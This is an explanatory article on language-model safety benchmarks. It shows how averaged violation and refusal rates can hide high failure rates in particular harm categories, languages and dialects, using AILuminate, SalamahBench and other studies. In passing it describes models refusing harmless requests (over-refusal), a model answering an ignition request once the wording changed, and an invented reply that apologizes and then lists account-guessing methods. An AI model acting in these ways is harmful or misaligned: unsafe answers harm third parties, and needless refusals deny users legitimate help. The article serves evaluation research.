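# How average safety scores for language models hide failures in particular harm categories, languages and dialects

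## What a language model safety score measures

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that produces text in response to written input. More than a billion people now use AI, and some ask for things that could hurt somebody, such as instructions for a weapon or a stranger's home address. Developers train their models to handle these requests safely, then they and outside testers run safety tests to check how well the training worked.

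A test can involve many thousands of requests, but readers often see only a single number, such as the percentage of harmful requests that the model refused. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the testing firm's Safety Index, which combines five evaluations into one score for each model. A score like this is an average, and the requests behind it differ in type of harm, language, dialect and who seems to be asking. A model with a low overall failure rate may fail far more often on some kinds of requests.

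### How a safety test works

Testers send the model a set of prompts (the text a user sends to a model) and record its response to each one. A grader labels each response safe or unsafe under written rules, and the testers count the labels.

AILuminate is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, from the nonprofit consortium MLCommons. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two English sets of 12,000 prompts each. Developers can practice on one set. MLCommons keeps the other confidential and uses it for official results, because a model can do well on familiar prompts and worse on new ones. Contractors wrote the prompts to fit particular types of harm, so none come from real users' conversations. Each test consists of one prompt and one response, so it leaves out harm that builds up over a long exchange.

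The grading rules apply to the response, not the prompt, so a harmless answer to an alarming question counts as safe. General information that anyone could find and that is too vague to act on is usually acceptable, but a response breaks the rules if it gathers available facts into a workable plan for a crime.

Having people grade every response would be slow and hard to repeat, so most tests use an automatic grader, a model that labels responses safe or unsafe. It is also called a judge or a safeguard model. AILuminate combines several graders, partly so that no single grader can skew the results toward its own developer's systems, and people check a small share of the labels. Ghosh and colleagues set up the combined grader to miss as few unsafe responses as possible. As a result, it flags many safe responses as unsafe, so the rates of unsafe responses it produces are probably too high.

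The main result is the violation rate, the share of the model's responses that the grader judges unsafe. If 120 of 12,000 responses are unsafe, the violation rate is 1%. Many papers call this the attack success rate (ASR). *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that such pass-or-fail proportions are the main or only metric in 79% of 210 safety benchmarks.

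### Why "refused" and "safe" are different labels

The refusal rate is the share of prompts, harmful or harmless, that the model declines to answer. Counting refusals of harmful prompts as successes and everything else as failures can misjudge responses to requests like this invented one: "My ex changed her email password. How do I get into her account?"

| Response | Refused? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
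| The model declines and adds nothing. | Yes | Yes |
| The model explains that breaking in is probably illegal and suggests ways to ask for shared photos back. | No | Yes |
| The model lists ways to guess the answers to her security questions. | No | No |
| The model apologizes and declines, then lists the same guessing methods "for awareness." | Depends on the grader | No |

A count of refusals treats both the legal warning and the guessing methods as non-refusals, although only the guessing methods would help anyone break in. A grader that looks for stock phrases would wrongly record the apology followed by a list as a refusal, while a grader that reads the whole response would not.

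The share of a model's responses labeled as refusals can be much lower than the share labeled safe. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tested Arabic language models on 49,620 harmful prompts. One automatic grader labeled 34,120 of the responses from a model named Fanar 2 as refusals (69%) and 45,045 as safe (91%), so at least 10,925 responses were labeled safe but not refusals. Counting every non-refusal as a failure would give a failure rate of 31%. The grader labeled 2,075 responses unsafe and another 2,500 "controversial," meaning that the harm depends on context. The violation rate is 4.2% if only the unsafe responses count and 9.2% if the controversial ones count too.

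Training methods have also moved away from refusal as the goal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts that asked for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model refused the more suspiciously worded prompt and fully answered the other. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a training reward that multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so a seriously unsafe answer gets no reward and a bare refusal gets little. This trains the model to give general or partial help when that is safe. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts could therefore fall while its responses became safer.

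*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models. Three factors explained most of the variation between models. One was how strictly a model refuses, which was separate from truthfulness and from what the researchers call contextual harm. A high score on some benchmarks may therefore owe much to a general readiness to refuse.

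A model that readily refuses harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones, which is called over-refusal. For instance, it might refuse to explain how a user can get into their own email account because of the words "get into." The Safety Index accounts for over-refusal because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. Artificial Analysis averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusal rate. This correction adds another layer of averaging, so two models can have the same score even if one answers too many harmful requests and the other refuses too many harmless ones.

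### Grouping the prompts

Testers can sort prompts by harm category, language, dialect and apparent user (what the wording suggests about the person asking). A stratum is a group of prompts that share one of these features, such as all the prompts in French. A cell is a group that shares two or more, such as privacy requests in Moroccan Arabic.

Dividing a benchmark's prompts into groups quickly leaves few in each. AILuminate has 1,000 prompts in each harm category, with about 500 for each of two types of user. One type asks for harmful material outright, while the other knows a little about safety training and offers an excuse, such as claiming to be an AI-safety researcher. The first version grades models on each category but not on each user type, and Ghosh and colleagues list grades by user type as a possible improvement.

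If a test's French prompts ask for different things than its English ones, a difference in violation rates could come from the requests rather than the language. Testers can avoid this with paired prompts, which make the same request in several languages or dialects. SalamahBench has 8,270 requests, each written in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal written variety, and in five regional dialects.

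The MLCommons list has become a common reference for classifying harms. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) presented an early version, with categories that were each defined and meant not to overlap. The list in version 1.0 has twelve categories in three groups.

| Group | Harm categories |
|---|---|
| Physical hazards | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive) |
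| Nonphysical hazards | Nonviolent crimes; privacy; hate; defamation; intellectual property |
| Contextual hazards | Specialized advice (elections, finance, health, law); sexual content |

In most of the crime categories, a response may describe the crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. In the privacy category, a response is unsafe if it contains sensitive, non-public information that could threaten someone's security, such as a bank account number. Specialized advice without a disclaimer counts as unsafe even if it is correct. Each unsafe response adds one to the total, so a health answer without a disclaimer counts as much as working instructions for nerve gas.

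The contextual hazards matter only in some products. Erotic text may be a feature of one chatbot and unacceptable in an app for children, so testers can leave that category out. Abdelnasser and colleagues use the MLCommons list but drop specialized advice, because automatic graders could not reliably judge the disclaimers. Two "overall" rates can therefore cover different harms even when both tests start from the same list.

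AILuminate also assigns each response to the category of its prompt, whatever the response contains. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a defamation prompt that leads to a response containing no defamation but offering help with a nonviolent crime. AILuminate counts that response under defamation. A category's violation rate is therefore the rate at which prompts of that type lead to unsafe responses of any type.

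### Two ways to average

MLCommons publishes overall and harm-category grades for each system it tests in English and French. Testers can combine category results into one overall rate using either of two averages. The table below uses invented numbers for a test with three categories.

| Harm category | Prompts | Unsafe responses | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 600 | 6 | 1% |
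| Hate | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Privacy | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 42 | |

The pooled average is the violation rate over all prompts together:

(6 + 6 + 30) ÷ (600 + 300 + 100) = 42 ÷ 1,000 = 4.2%

Larger categories count for more, so the 600 prompts about violent crime pull the result down. The category-balanced average is the mean of the categories' violation rates, with each category counting equally:

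(1% + 2% + 30%) ÷ 3 = 11%

Statisticians call these the micro-average and the macro-average. They differ here by 6.8 percentage points, and both are far below the 30% for privacy.

The two averages are equal when every category has the same number of prompts, as in AILuminate, but they differ in SalamahBench, where the categories vary in size. When controversial responses are counted as unsafe, Fanar 2 has a pooled average failure rate of 9.2% and a category-balanced average of about 12.7% across the six varieties of Arabic. ALLaM 2, another Arabic model, has averages of 4.4% and about 6.8%, so its category-balanced failure rate is about 1.5 times its pooled rate. Some of the difference may come from prompts that fit none of the named categories, which only the pooled average includes.

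Neither average reflects how people use a model, because neither weights each stratum by its share of real use, called its deployment weight. The test's designers chose to make the categories equal in size. Nuclear and other indiscriminate weapons therefore account for 1,000 prompts, a twelfth of the test, but their share of real harmful requests may differ.

### Origins in medical imaging and face analysis

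Researchers found this problem in medical imaging before chatbots were common. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, used the name "hidden stratification" for data containing unrecognized subsets of cases that can affect a model's performance. They examined a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients with a chest drain and 0.77 on patients without one. A chest drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worse on untreated patients, whose condition can be fatal. Patients with drains made up 80% of the collapsed-lung cases and dominated the overall score. Language model tests can also lack labels for important subsets. AraSafe, one of the datasets used in SalamahBench,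 contains prompts in several varieties of Arabic but doesn't label each prompt's variety, so nobody can use its labels to calculate a violation rate for each dialect.

The case for looking at cells draws heavily on *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but error rates ranged from 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Looking at gender or skin type alone would have understated the problem. Microsoft's program had an error rate of 10.7% on women and 12.9% on darker-skinned people, but 20.8% on darker-skinned women. A language model could likewise have moderate violation rates for privacy requests and for Moroccan Arabic, but a much higher rate for privacy requests in Moroccan Arabic.

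The researchers in both studies worried that a good overall figure could justify deploying a system that failed the people in one group. The same concern applies to a language model's safety score. The questions are how far the results for the worst harm categories, languages and dialects are from the average, and whether the gap is large enough to change a decision, such as which model to buy or whether to release one in a given language.

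## How an average can hide a high failure rate

Every overall violation rate is a weighted average of the rates in the strata. Write pₖ for the violation rate in stratum k and wₖ for that stratum's weight, meaning its share of the average. The weights add up to 1, and the overall rate F is

F = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The pooled and category-balanced averages differ only in their weights. In the earlier example with three harm categories, the pooled average weights each category by its share of the prompts, which gives (0.6 × 1%) + (0.3 × 2%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 4.2%. The category-balanced average weights each category by one third.

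The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) points out that the average failure rate, F, always lies between the lowest and highest stratum rates. So if the rates differ between strata, the model fails more often than its average in at least one stratum.

Testers can also introduce weights unintentionally when they choose what to count. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) examined TS-Guard, a safeguard model, on 731 labeled steps from 197 interactions with AI agents. Harmful interactions averaged about seven steps and harmless ones fewer than two, so unsafe cases made up 72% of the steps but 37% of the interactions. TS-Guard's F1 score was 0.902 when every step counted equally and 0.719 when every interaction did. F1 combines the share of unsafe cases the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Balanced accuracy, which averages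 the accuracy on unsafe and safe cases, was similar under both weightings (0.754 and 0.776). Most of the fall in F1 probably came from the change in weights, because F1 depends on how common unsafe cases are.

### The highest rate an average allows

No violation rate can be negative, so one stratum's contribution wₖpₖ cannot exceed the total F. Dividing by the weight gives an upper limit on the stratum's rate:

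pₖ ≤ F ÷ wₖ

For an overall violation rate of 1%, the limits are as follows.

| Stratum's share of the prompts | Highest possible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |
| One twelfth | 12% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% or less | 100% |

A model that gives unsafe responses to 120 of a test's 12,000 prompts has an average failure rate of 1%. If all 120 of those prompts are in a dialect that has only 240 prompts in the test, the model fails on half the prompts in that dialect and on none of the others.

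The same arithmetic applies to real benchmarks. Abdelnasser and colleagues used the same number of prompts in each of six varieties of Arabic, so an overall violation rate of 4% could hide a rate of 24% in one variety if the other five had no violations. It could also hide a rate of 100% in any group that makes up 4% or less of the prompts. The researchers found that aggregate scores can conceal differences between harm categories.

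A stratum can reach the limit only if the model never fails in any other stratum, so the limit is lower when the others are known to contain violations. If the average is 1% and the violation rate in the rest of the test is at least 0.5%, a stratum with 2% of the prompts can have a rate of at most (1% − 0.98 × 0.5%) ÷ 0.02 = 25.5%. The inequality also limits how widespread a problem can be. With the same 1% average, strata with violation rates of 50% or more can hold at most 2% of the prompts in total. A low average is therefore good evidence against widespread failure on the test, but weak evidence about the failure rate in any small group.

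### Why separate tables can miss a cell

Breaking the results down by harm category or by dialect helps, but each figure is still an average. Suppose a test covers ten harm categories in ten dialects, with 1,000 prompts for each of the 100 combinations. The model's violation rate is 60% on privacy requests in Moroccan Arabic and 0.4% in the other 99 combinations.

| Group | Prompts | Unsafe responses | Violation rate |
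|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 100,000 | 996 | 0.996% |
| Privacy, all dialects | 10,000 | 636 | 6.36% |
| Moroccan Arabic, all categories | 10,000 | 636 | 6.36% |
| Any other category or dialect | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |
| Privacy in Moroccan Arabic | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |

A tester with one table by category and another by dialect would see a failure rate of 6.36% for privacy requests and the same rate for Moroccan prompts. These rates are high enough to justify a closer look, but they are about a tenth of the rate for Moroccan privacy requests. The tester would see the same two rates if the model had a moderate problem with all privacy requests and with all Moroccan prompts.

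When a model fails often in two combinations of harm category and dialect, separate tables of results by category and by dialect may not show which combinations they are. If the model fails often on privacy requests in Moroccan Arabic and on hate requests in Egyptian Arabic, both tables look the same as they would if it failed on privacy requests in Egyptian Arabic and hate requests in Moroccan Arabic. Only the results for each combination of category and dialect can distinguish the two cases.

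Separate tables for each feature can show no difference even when the gap between combined groups is as large as possible. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagined a population split evenly by race and gender, and a program that gives a positive label only to Black men and white women. The program labels 50% of men, women, Black people and white people positive, but its rate is 100% for two of the four combinations of race and gender and 0% for the other two. The researchers found similar, less extreme patterns when they applied standard machine learning methods to real datasets. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) states mathematically that, in general, equal rates on each separate feature place no limit on the gap between combined groups.

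Checking every cell soon becomes impractical. Twelve harm categories, ten dialects and two user types make 240 cells, so a test with 12,000 prompts would have 50 in each. A single unsafe response would then move a cell's failure rate by 2 percentage points.

Some of the groups with the worst results may also have no label. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used the data themselves to find groups of patients on whom a medical system did unusually well or badly. The system's sensitivity, the share of real cases it caught, ranged from 10% to 98% across these groups. Among groups defined by recorded details such as race, the largest difference from the average was 13 percentage points. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues likewise found that simple methods for grouping similar cases can help identify hidden subsets. However, a search for extreme groups will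 find some that are extreme partly by chance.

### When the better model depends on the weights

The choice of weights can determine which of two models has the higher average score. The example below uses two invented models and a test with two harm categories.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Average at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 20% | 10.5% |
| Model B | 4% | 5% | 4.5% |

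Model B has the lower average at equal weights. If w is the share of real use that falls in category 1, model A's average is w × 1% + (1 − w) × 20%, or (20 − 19w)%, and model B's is (5 − w)%. Model A therefore has the lower average when category 1 makes up more than five sixths of use. At 90%, model A's violation rate is 2.9% and model B's is 4.1%. A company whose users almost never ask about category 2 could reasonably choose model A, while one with a more even mix should choose model B.

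In tests of ability, a model that beats another in one category often loses to it in a different one. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) ranked open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on English questions grouped by subject. In 29.5% of the pairs of models, the one that did better on science did worse on art and sports. Giving one of these subjects enough weight would reverse the overall order of any such pair.

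Economists have studied the same problem in indices that rank countries. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, proved a rule usually called dominance. Applied to violation rates, it means that model A is at least as good as model B under every possible weighting if and only if A's rate is no higher than B's in every stratum. If A is no worse in each stratum, its weighted average cannot be worse. If A is worse in even one stratum, B comes out ahead when that stratum gets all the weight.

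Few comparisons between close competitors pass such a strict test, so Foster and colleagues also measured how robust a ranking is. They divide the leader's lead at the initial weights by the sum of that lead and the other model's largest possible lead under any weights. Model B leads by 6 points at equal weights, and model A's largest possible lead is 3 points, so the robustness is 6 ÷ (6 + 3), or two thirds. This means that up to two thirds of the equal weighting could be replaced with any other weighting without putting model A ahead. Replacing two thirds of it with a weighting that counts only category 1 gives that category a weight of (1/3 × 1/2) + 2/3 = 5/6, the switching point found above.

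Their example was the Human Development Index, which then gave equal weight to health, education and standard of living. In the 2004 data, Australia led Sweden by 0.006, and Ireland led Canada by the same margin. Australia was ahead in all three areas, so no weighting could reverse its lead. Canada was ahead of Ireland in health, and the robustness of Ireland's lead was only 14.3%. The size of a lead is therefore a poor guide to whether it depends on the weights. Across all 177 countries, about 70% of the pairwise rankings held under every weighting, but among the top ten countries only 4 of 45 did. The order of language models with nearly equal safety scores could be just as sensitive to the weights.

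In practice, a ranking only needs to hold under plausible weights. Seth and McGillivray proposed agreeing on a minimum and maximum weight for each component and testing the ranking within those limits. If everyone accepts that category 1 makes up between 30% and 70% of use, they don't need to agree on an exact figure, because model B wins at both ends of that range and therefore everywhere in between.

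### Simpson's paradox

A model that is better in every stratum is guaranteed a better average only when both models face the same mix of prompts. If the mixes differ, it can still have the worse overall rate. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, which Edward Simpson described in 1951. In this invented example, each model's developer reports results from its own users.

| | English prompts | Swahili prompts | Overall |
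|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 unsafe of 200 (2%) | 80 unsafe of 800 (10%) | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) |
| Model B | 24 unsafe of 800 (3%) | 24 unsafe of 200 (12%) | 48 of 1,000 (4.8%) |

Model A has the lower violation rate in both languages, but its overall rate is nearly twice model B's because most of its prompts are in Swahili, where both models do worse. If half of each model's prompts were in Swahili, model A's rate would be 6% and model B's 7.5%.

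The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a real example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of people with confirmed infections died in Italy than in China, although the share was higher in China within every age group. As with the two models, the overall comparison combined how dangerous the disease was for a person of a given age with how old the patients were.

A reversal also requires the two models' stratum rates to overlap. With the right mixes, model A's average can exceed model B's, but only because A's worst rate (10%) is higher than B's best (3%). The encyclopedia describes simulations in which the estimated probability of a reversal was at most 3%. That may not be reassuring here, because the simulations generated tables at random, while products attract different users for non-random reasons.

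Benchmarks avoid the paradox because every model gets the same prompts. The risk is greater when someone compares failure rates from two companies' user data or from each company's own tests. The risk also arises when someone tracks one product over time, because its violation rate can rise after a launch in a new country even if the model has improved in every language.

An average can also hide changes more simply, when gains on some questions cancel losses on others. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a model to be less biased on one attribute affects its treatment of others. The pooled analysis showed no side effects, but separating the results by context revealed significant losses in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but comparing results on the same questions before and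 after training cannot produce a reversal like the one in the table.

### How far new weights can move an average

People often know a model's rate in each stratum before they know the right weights. They can still work out how much the weights could matter. Replacing the weights wₖ with new weights vₖ changes the average by

(v₁ − w₁)p₁ + (v₂ − w₂)p₂ + (v₃ − w₃)p₃ + …

Both sets of weights add up to 1, so whatever some strata gain, others must lose. The total amount moved is half the sum of the absolute changes, because that sum counts each movement twice, once as a loss and once as a gain. The average rises most if all the moved weight leaves the stratum with the lowest rate and goes to the one with the highest. Hence

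change in the average ≤ ½ × (|v₁ − w₁| + |v₂ − w₂| + …) × (highest rate − lowest rate)

The same limit applies when the average falls. In the three-category example, switching from the pooled to the category-balanced average moves 26.7% of the weight, and the categories' failure rates range from 1% to 30%. The average can therefore change by at most 0.267 × 29, or about 7.7 percentage points. The actual change of 6.8 points is close to the limit because nearly all of that weight moves from the category with the lowest failure rate to the one with the highest.

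When strata have similar failure rates, their weights hardly affect the average. If every rate is between 2% and 4%, changing the weights can't move the average by more than 2 percentage points. But if one stratum has a rate of 60%, even a small error in its weight matters, because shifting 5% of the total weight to it from a stratum with no failures raises the average by 3 points.

Reweighting often changes an average by much less than the maximum possible. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about building rules. The paper gave life-safety questions three times the weight of general ones and rules-compliance questions twice the weight. These weights could have changed the error rate by up to about 17%, but they changed it by about 4% because errors were only slightly more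 common on the safety-critical questions. New weights have a large effect only when they favor strata with unusually high or low error rates.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, studied how well averages represent 36 models' accuracy on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Their measure, Harmony, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model performs about equally well across a benchmark's subdomains. They removed very similar questions to make each benchmark more balanced. Average accuracy often shifted significantly on benchmarks with low Harmony, such as the medical test PubMedQA, and stayed fairly stable on those with high Harmony, such as the reading test BoolQ. This pattern matches the formula's prediction, but they also removed more questions from the low-Harmony benchmarks. The subdomains' weights therefore changed more in those benchmarks, which could partly explain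 the larger shifts.

Harmony measures how evenly a model performs, but like an average, it would be poor at detecting failures confined to a small stratum. If a model had no failures in 49 of 50 equal strata and a violation rate of 50% in the last, its Harmony would be 0.995, almost perfect, because the formula reduces the weight of the outlying stratum to nearly zero and the other 49 are perfectly even.

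### The case for a single number

The most important advantage of averages is stability. If a model's true violation rate is 1%, a test with 12,000 independent prompts will usually produce a result between 0.8% and 1.2%. With the same true rate, a cell of 50 prompts will produce a result of 0% about 61% of the time and 2% or more the rest of the time. A buyer comparing two models on such a cell would mostly see differences due to chance.

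A fixed average also makes cherry-picking harder. Almost any model will lead in some of the 240 cells and trail in others, so developers and critics can each pick the cells that suit them. If the testers publish the weights used in the average before seeing the results, neither side can choose which figure counts. Everyone can also compare models, or two versions of one model, in the same way.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide for people who rank countries, written with the European Commission's research center, lists similar benefits. A single figure is easier for the public to interpret than a long list of indicators, and it helps draw attention to a problem. The handbook also warns that such a figure may "disguise serious failings in some dimensions" and make it harder to find the right remedy if the method is not transparent. It describes a long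 dispute between "aggregators," who think a summary can capture something real, and "non-aggregators," who would publish only the separate indicators, mainly because they consider the weights used to combine them arbitrary.

For language models, that objection hardly affects a comparison in which one model is better in every stratum. It is much stronger when the strata represent different people. In an average, a low violation rate in English offsets a high one in Swahili, but a Swahili speaker gets no benefit from the English result.

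An alternative is to report the worst result instead of the mean. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool that lets readers switch between the two. In its worst-case setting, the tool takes each test item's lowest safety score across several conditions, then averages these scores over a cluster of items. This is stricter than an ordinary mean, but one very bad item can still have little effect on the cluster's score if the other items score well.

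### Why the worst stratum looks worse than it is

Reporting only the worst stratum avoids that last round of averaging, but chance can make that stratum look worse than it is. Suppose a test has 100 strata with 100 prompts each, and the model's true violation rate is exactly 1% in all of them. By chance, some strata will have no unsafe responses and others will have several. The probability that at least one shows a rate of 4% or more is about 84%, so the worst stratum's reported rate would probably be at least four times its true rate.

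*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) reports simulations of 5,000 people divided into between 5 and 150 groups. Every common measure of inequality between groups that it examined, including the gap between the best and worst groups, came out too high on average, even when the true rates were equal. The error grew as the groups became smaller and more numerous. Results from a test that covers 40 dialects and 12 harm categories could therefore seem to vary more by dialect than by category, even when the true variation is the same.

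The researchers' correction uses the variance, a standard measure of spread. On average, the variance of the observed group rates equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance, which is due to chance. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance therefore leaves an estimate of the true variance. Lum and colleagues also had to correct the usual method of calculating a margin of error, because it resamples the data and so adds more random variation. In simulations with equal true rates, the ordinary 95% intervals never contained the correct answer, while the corrected ones did more than 99% of the time. On census data, a program that predicts high incomes seemed to identify clearly different shares of high earners across races and across age groups. After the correction, the researchers could not rule out that the shares were equal.

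A related error affects model rankings. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that luck added between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points to the top scores on 14 benchmarks. Correcting for it lowered the leaders' score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, from 79.2% to 78.3%. Among models of equal ability, luck raises the scores near the top and lowers those near the bottom. It likewise lowers the score of a model's worst stratum when that stratum is chosen after seeing the results. In medical research, *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) notes that the estimated effect in a group of patients chosen for its extreme result is biased toward that extreme, and that the usual confidence interval is too narrow.

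An unrestricted search for a bad group always succeeds because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, anyone can accuse an imperfect system of being unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. Testers can guard against this by naming the strata before they see any results. If they want to search freely, they can use half of the prompts to find the worst stratum and the other half to measure its violation rate. Luck in the first half then doesn't affect the reported rate, but the smaller sample makes that rate less precise.

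Leaving out small strata would also reduce the noise, but Lum and colleagues warn that this could further marginalize already marginalized people. Writing more prompts for those strata is slower but keeps them in the test. If the true violation rate in a dialect is 10%, the standard error (the typical chance error) is 4.2 percentage points with 50 prompts and 1.1 points with 800.

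## Failure rates by type of harm in benchmarks and developers' reports

Language models fail much more often on some types of harm than on others, and these differences can be larger than the differences between models. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) tested 20 commercial models on ten types of harm and called the resulting grid of scores the Aymara LLM Risk and Responsibility Matrix. Contreras works for Aymara, a startup that sells safety evaluations, so it gains when models appear to need testing. The models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were current in mid-2025. Newer ones have since replaced them, but the matrix still shows how much one model's results can vary across types of harm.

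Contreras wrote a policy of a few sentences for each type of harm, and Aymara's software used it to generate 25 English prompts meant to provoke a violation. The software also graded the responses. A second AI system looked for prompts on which the grades seemed inconsistent across models. Contreras removed 24 of them, leaving 226 prompts and 4,520 responses. On a sample of 226 responses, the automatic grades matched a human rater's 93% of the time.

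| Type of harm | Prompts | Average violation rate | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 22 | 4.3% | 0% to 22.7% |
| Malicious use, such as scams | 25 | 8.2% | 0% to 32.0% |
| Hate speech and bias | 22 | 8.9% | 0% to 31.8% |
| Illegal activities | 25 | 15.4% | 0% to 48.0% |
| Self-harm | 22 | 20.5% | 0% to 50.0% |
| Copyright | 22 | 23.4% | 0% to 72.7% |
| Child and animal abuse | 23 | 25.0% | 4.3% to 56.5% |
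| Sexually explicit content | 23 | 40.0% | 0% to 91.3% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 20 | 46.2% | 10.0% to 80.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 22 | 75.7% | 54.5% to 90.9% |

The average failure rate over all models and types of harm was 26.8%. Without the privacy prompts, it would have been 21.3%. Model averages ranged from 13.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 to 47.6% for Cohere's Command R. Even Claude Haiku 3.5 gave unsafe responses to 54.5% of the privacy prompts, about four times its average. Command R failed on 9.1% of the misinformation prompts, below Claude Haiku 3.5's average.

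The matrix has 200 scores, one for each combination of model and type of harm. Contreras's statistical tests imply that the type of harm accounts for about 64% of the variance in these scores and the model for about 15%. Only the 15% could come from a general tendency to refuse that affects every type of harm equally. The remaining 21% comes from chance and from models that do unusually well or badly on particular types of harm.

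After correcting for the number of comparisons, Contreras found no significant difference between any two models' averages, and attributed this to the small sample. The choice of test also contributed, because it treated the spread among a model's ten scores as random noise, although most of that spread comes from types of harm that are hard for every model. The test statistic was 1.68, compared with about 1 if the models did not differ. Removing the differences between types of harm first would raise it to about 6.4, so the models did differ by much more than chance would explain.

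Their exact order is less certain, because the five best averages lie within 0.9 percentage points of each other. A single response changes a model's average by 0.4 or 0.5 points, so about two responses separate first place from fifth. The order also depends on how one combines the scores. xAI's Grok 3 came 13th with an average violation rate of 31.3%, but it ties for second if one ranks the models by their worst result, because its rate was never above 59.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 came second by average (14.0%) but had a worst result of 68.2%.

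Each of these worst results is based on very few prompts. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave 12 unsafe responses to 22 privacy prompts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 73%. The pattern for privacy is clearer than any one model's rate, since all 20 models failed on more than half of the prompts. But all were tested on the same 22 prompts, and a different set might have been easier.

### Harder prompts and stricter rules

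A violation rate depends on the prompts and the grading rules as well as on the model. Contreras's example of a misinformation prompt is a question about whether 5G technology spreads COVID-19, which a model can pass by giving the correct answer. For sexually explicit content, Contreras told the software to write more explicit and challenging prompts. The average violation rate there was 40%, but the table doesn't separate out the effect of the extra instructions. Extra effort doesn't always produce a high rate, since Contreras also supplied example prompts for hate speech and the average there was only 8.9%.

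Aymara's privacy rules probably explain much of the category's high failure rate. They forbid any content falsely attributed to a real person, which would cover an invented interview with a celebrity. Contreras acknowledges that developers may see such requests as creative or satirical and so restrict them less. MLCommons' definition covers only sensitive, non-public information, so readers can't compare Aymara's privacy rate with AILuminate's, despite the similar category names.

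Some rules are also hard to apply. Five of the 24 prompts that Contreras removed for inconsistent grades concerned professional advice, more than any other type of harm. SalamahBench leaves out the corresponding MLCommons category for a similar reason. Three more of the removed prompts concerned copyright, including one that asked for the exact text of *War and Peace*, whose original text is no longer under copyright.

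Comparing models on the same prompts avoids part of this problem. Claude Haiku 3.5 had its worst result in privacy, with a violation rate of 54.5%, but no other model did better and the average was 75.7%, so the result doesn't suggest a weakness particular to that model. When every model fails often in one category, the models may share a real weakness, or the prompts and rules may be unusually demanding. Violation rates alone can't show which explanation is right. There is better evidence of a problem with one model when it fails much more often than others on the same prompts.

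### Small categories in HarmBench

Testers also choose which categories go into the average. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested eight open-weight models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used to measure how well models resist misuse. They kept 200 standard requests and dropped the copyright requests and those with additional context. Their method rewrites prompts by replacing the words that make them harmful, which works poorly when the harm depends on something outside the prompt.

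On the original English requests, violation rates ranged from 0% to 13%. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the highest rate, with 26 unsafe responses out of 200. Google's Gemma 4 31B gave 13 unsafe responses, and three models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, gave none.

These totals limit what any breakdown by category can show. Neuwinger and colleagues labeled each request with a broad type of harm and a more specific one. If 200 requests were divided evenly among 20 types, Llama's 26 unsafe responses could mean failure rates of 100% in two types, 60% in a third and 0% in the rest, or one or two failures in every type.

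A model with a 0% violation rate on a test did equally well in every category, but it may still fail on similar requests. If a model gives no unsafe responses to 200 randomly chosen requests, its true violation rate on requests of that kind is probably below 1.5%. For one type of harm with ten requests, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 26%. A row of zeros in a table could therefore make a model look equally safe in every category when some categories had too few requests to show this.

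### How AILuminate turns category results into a grade

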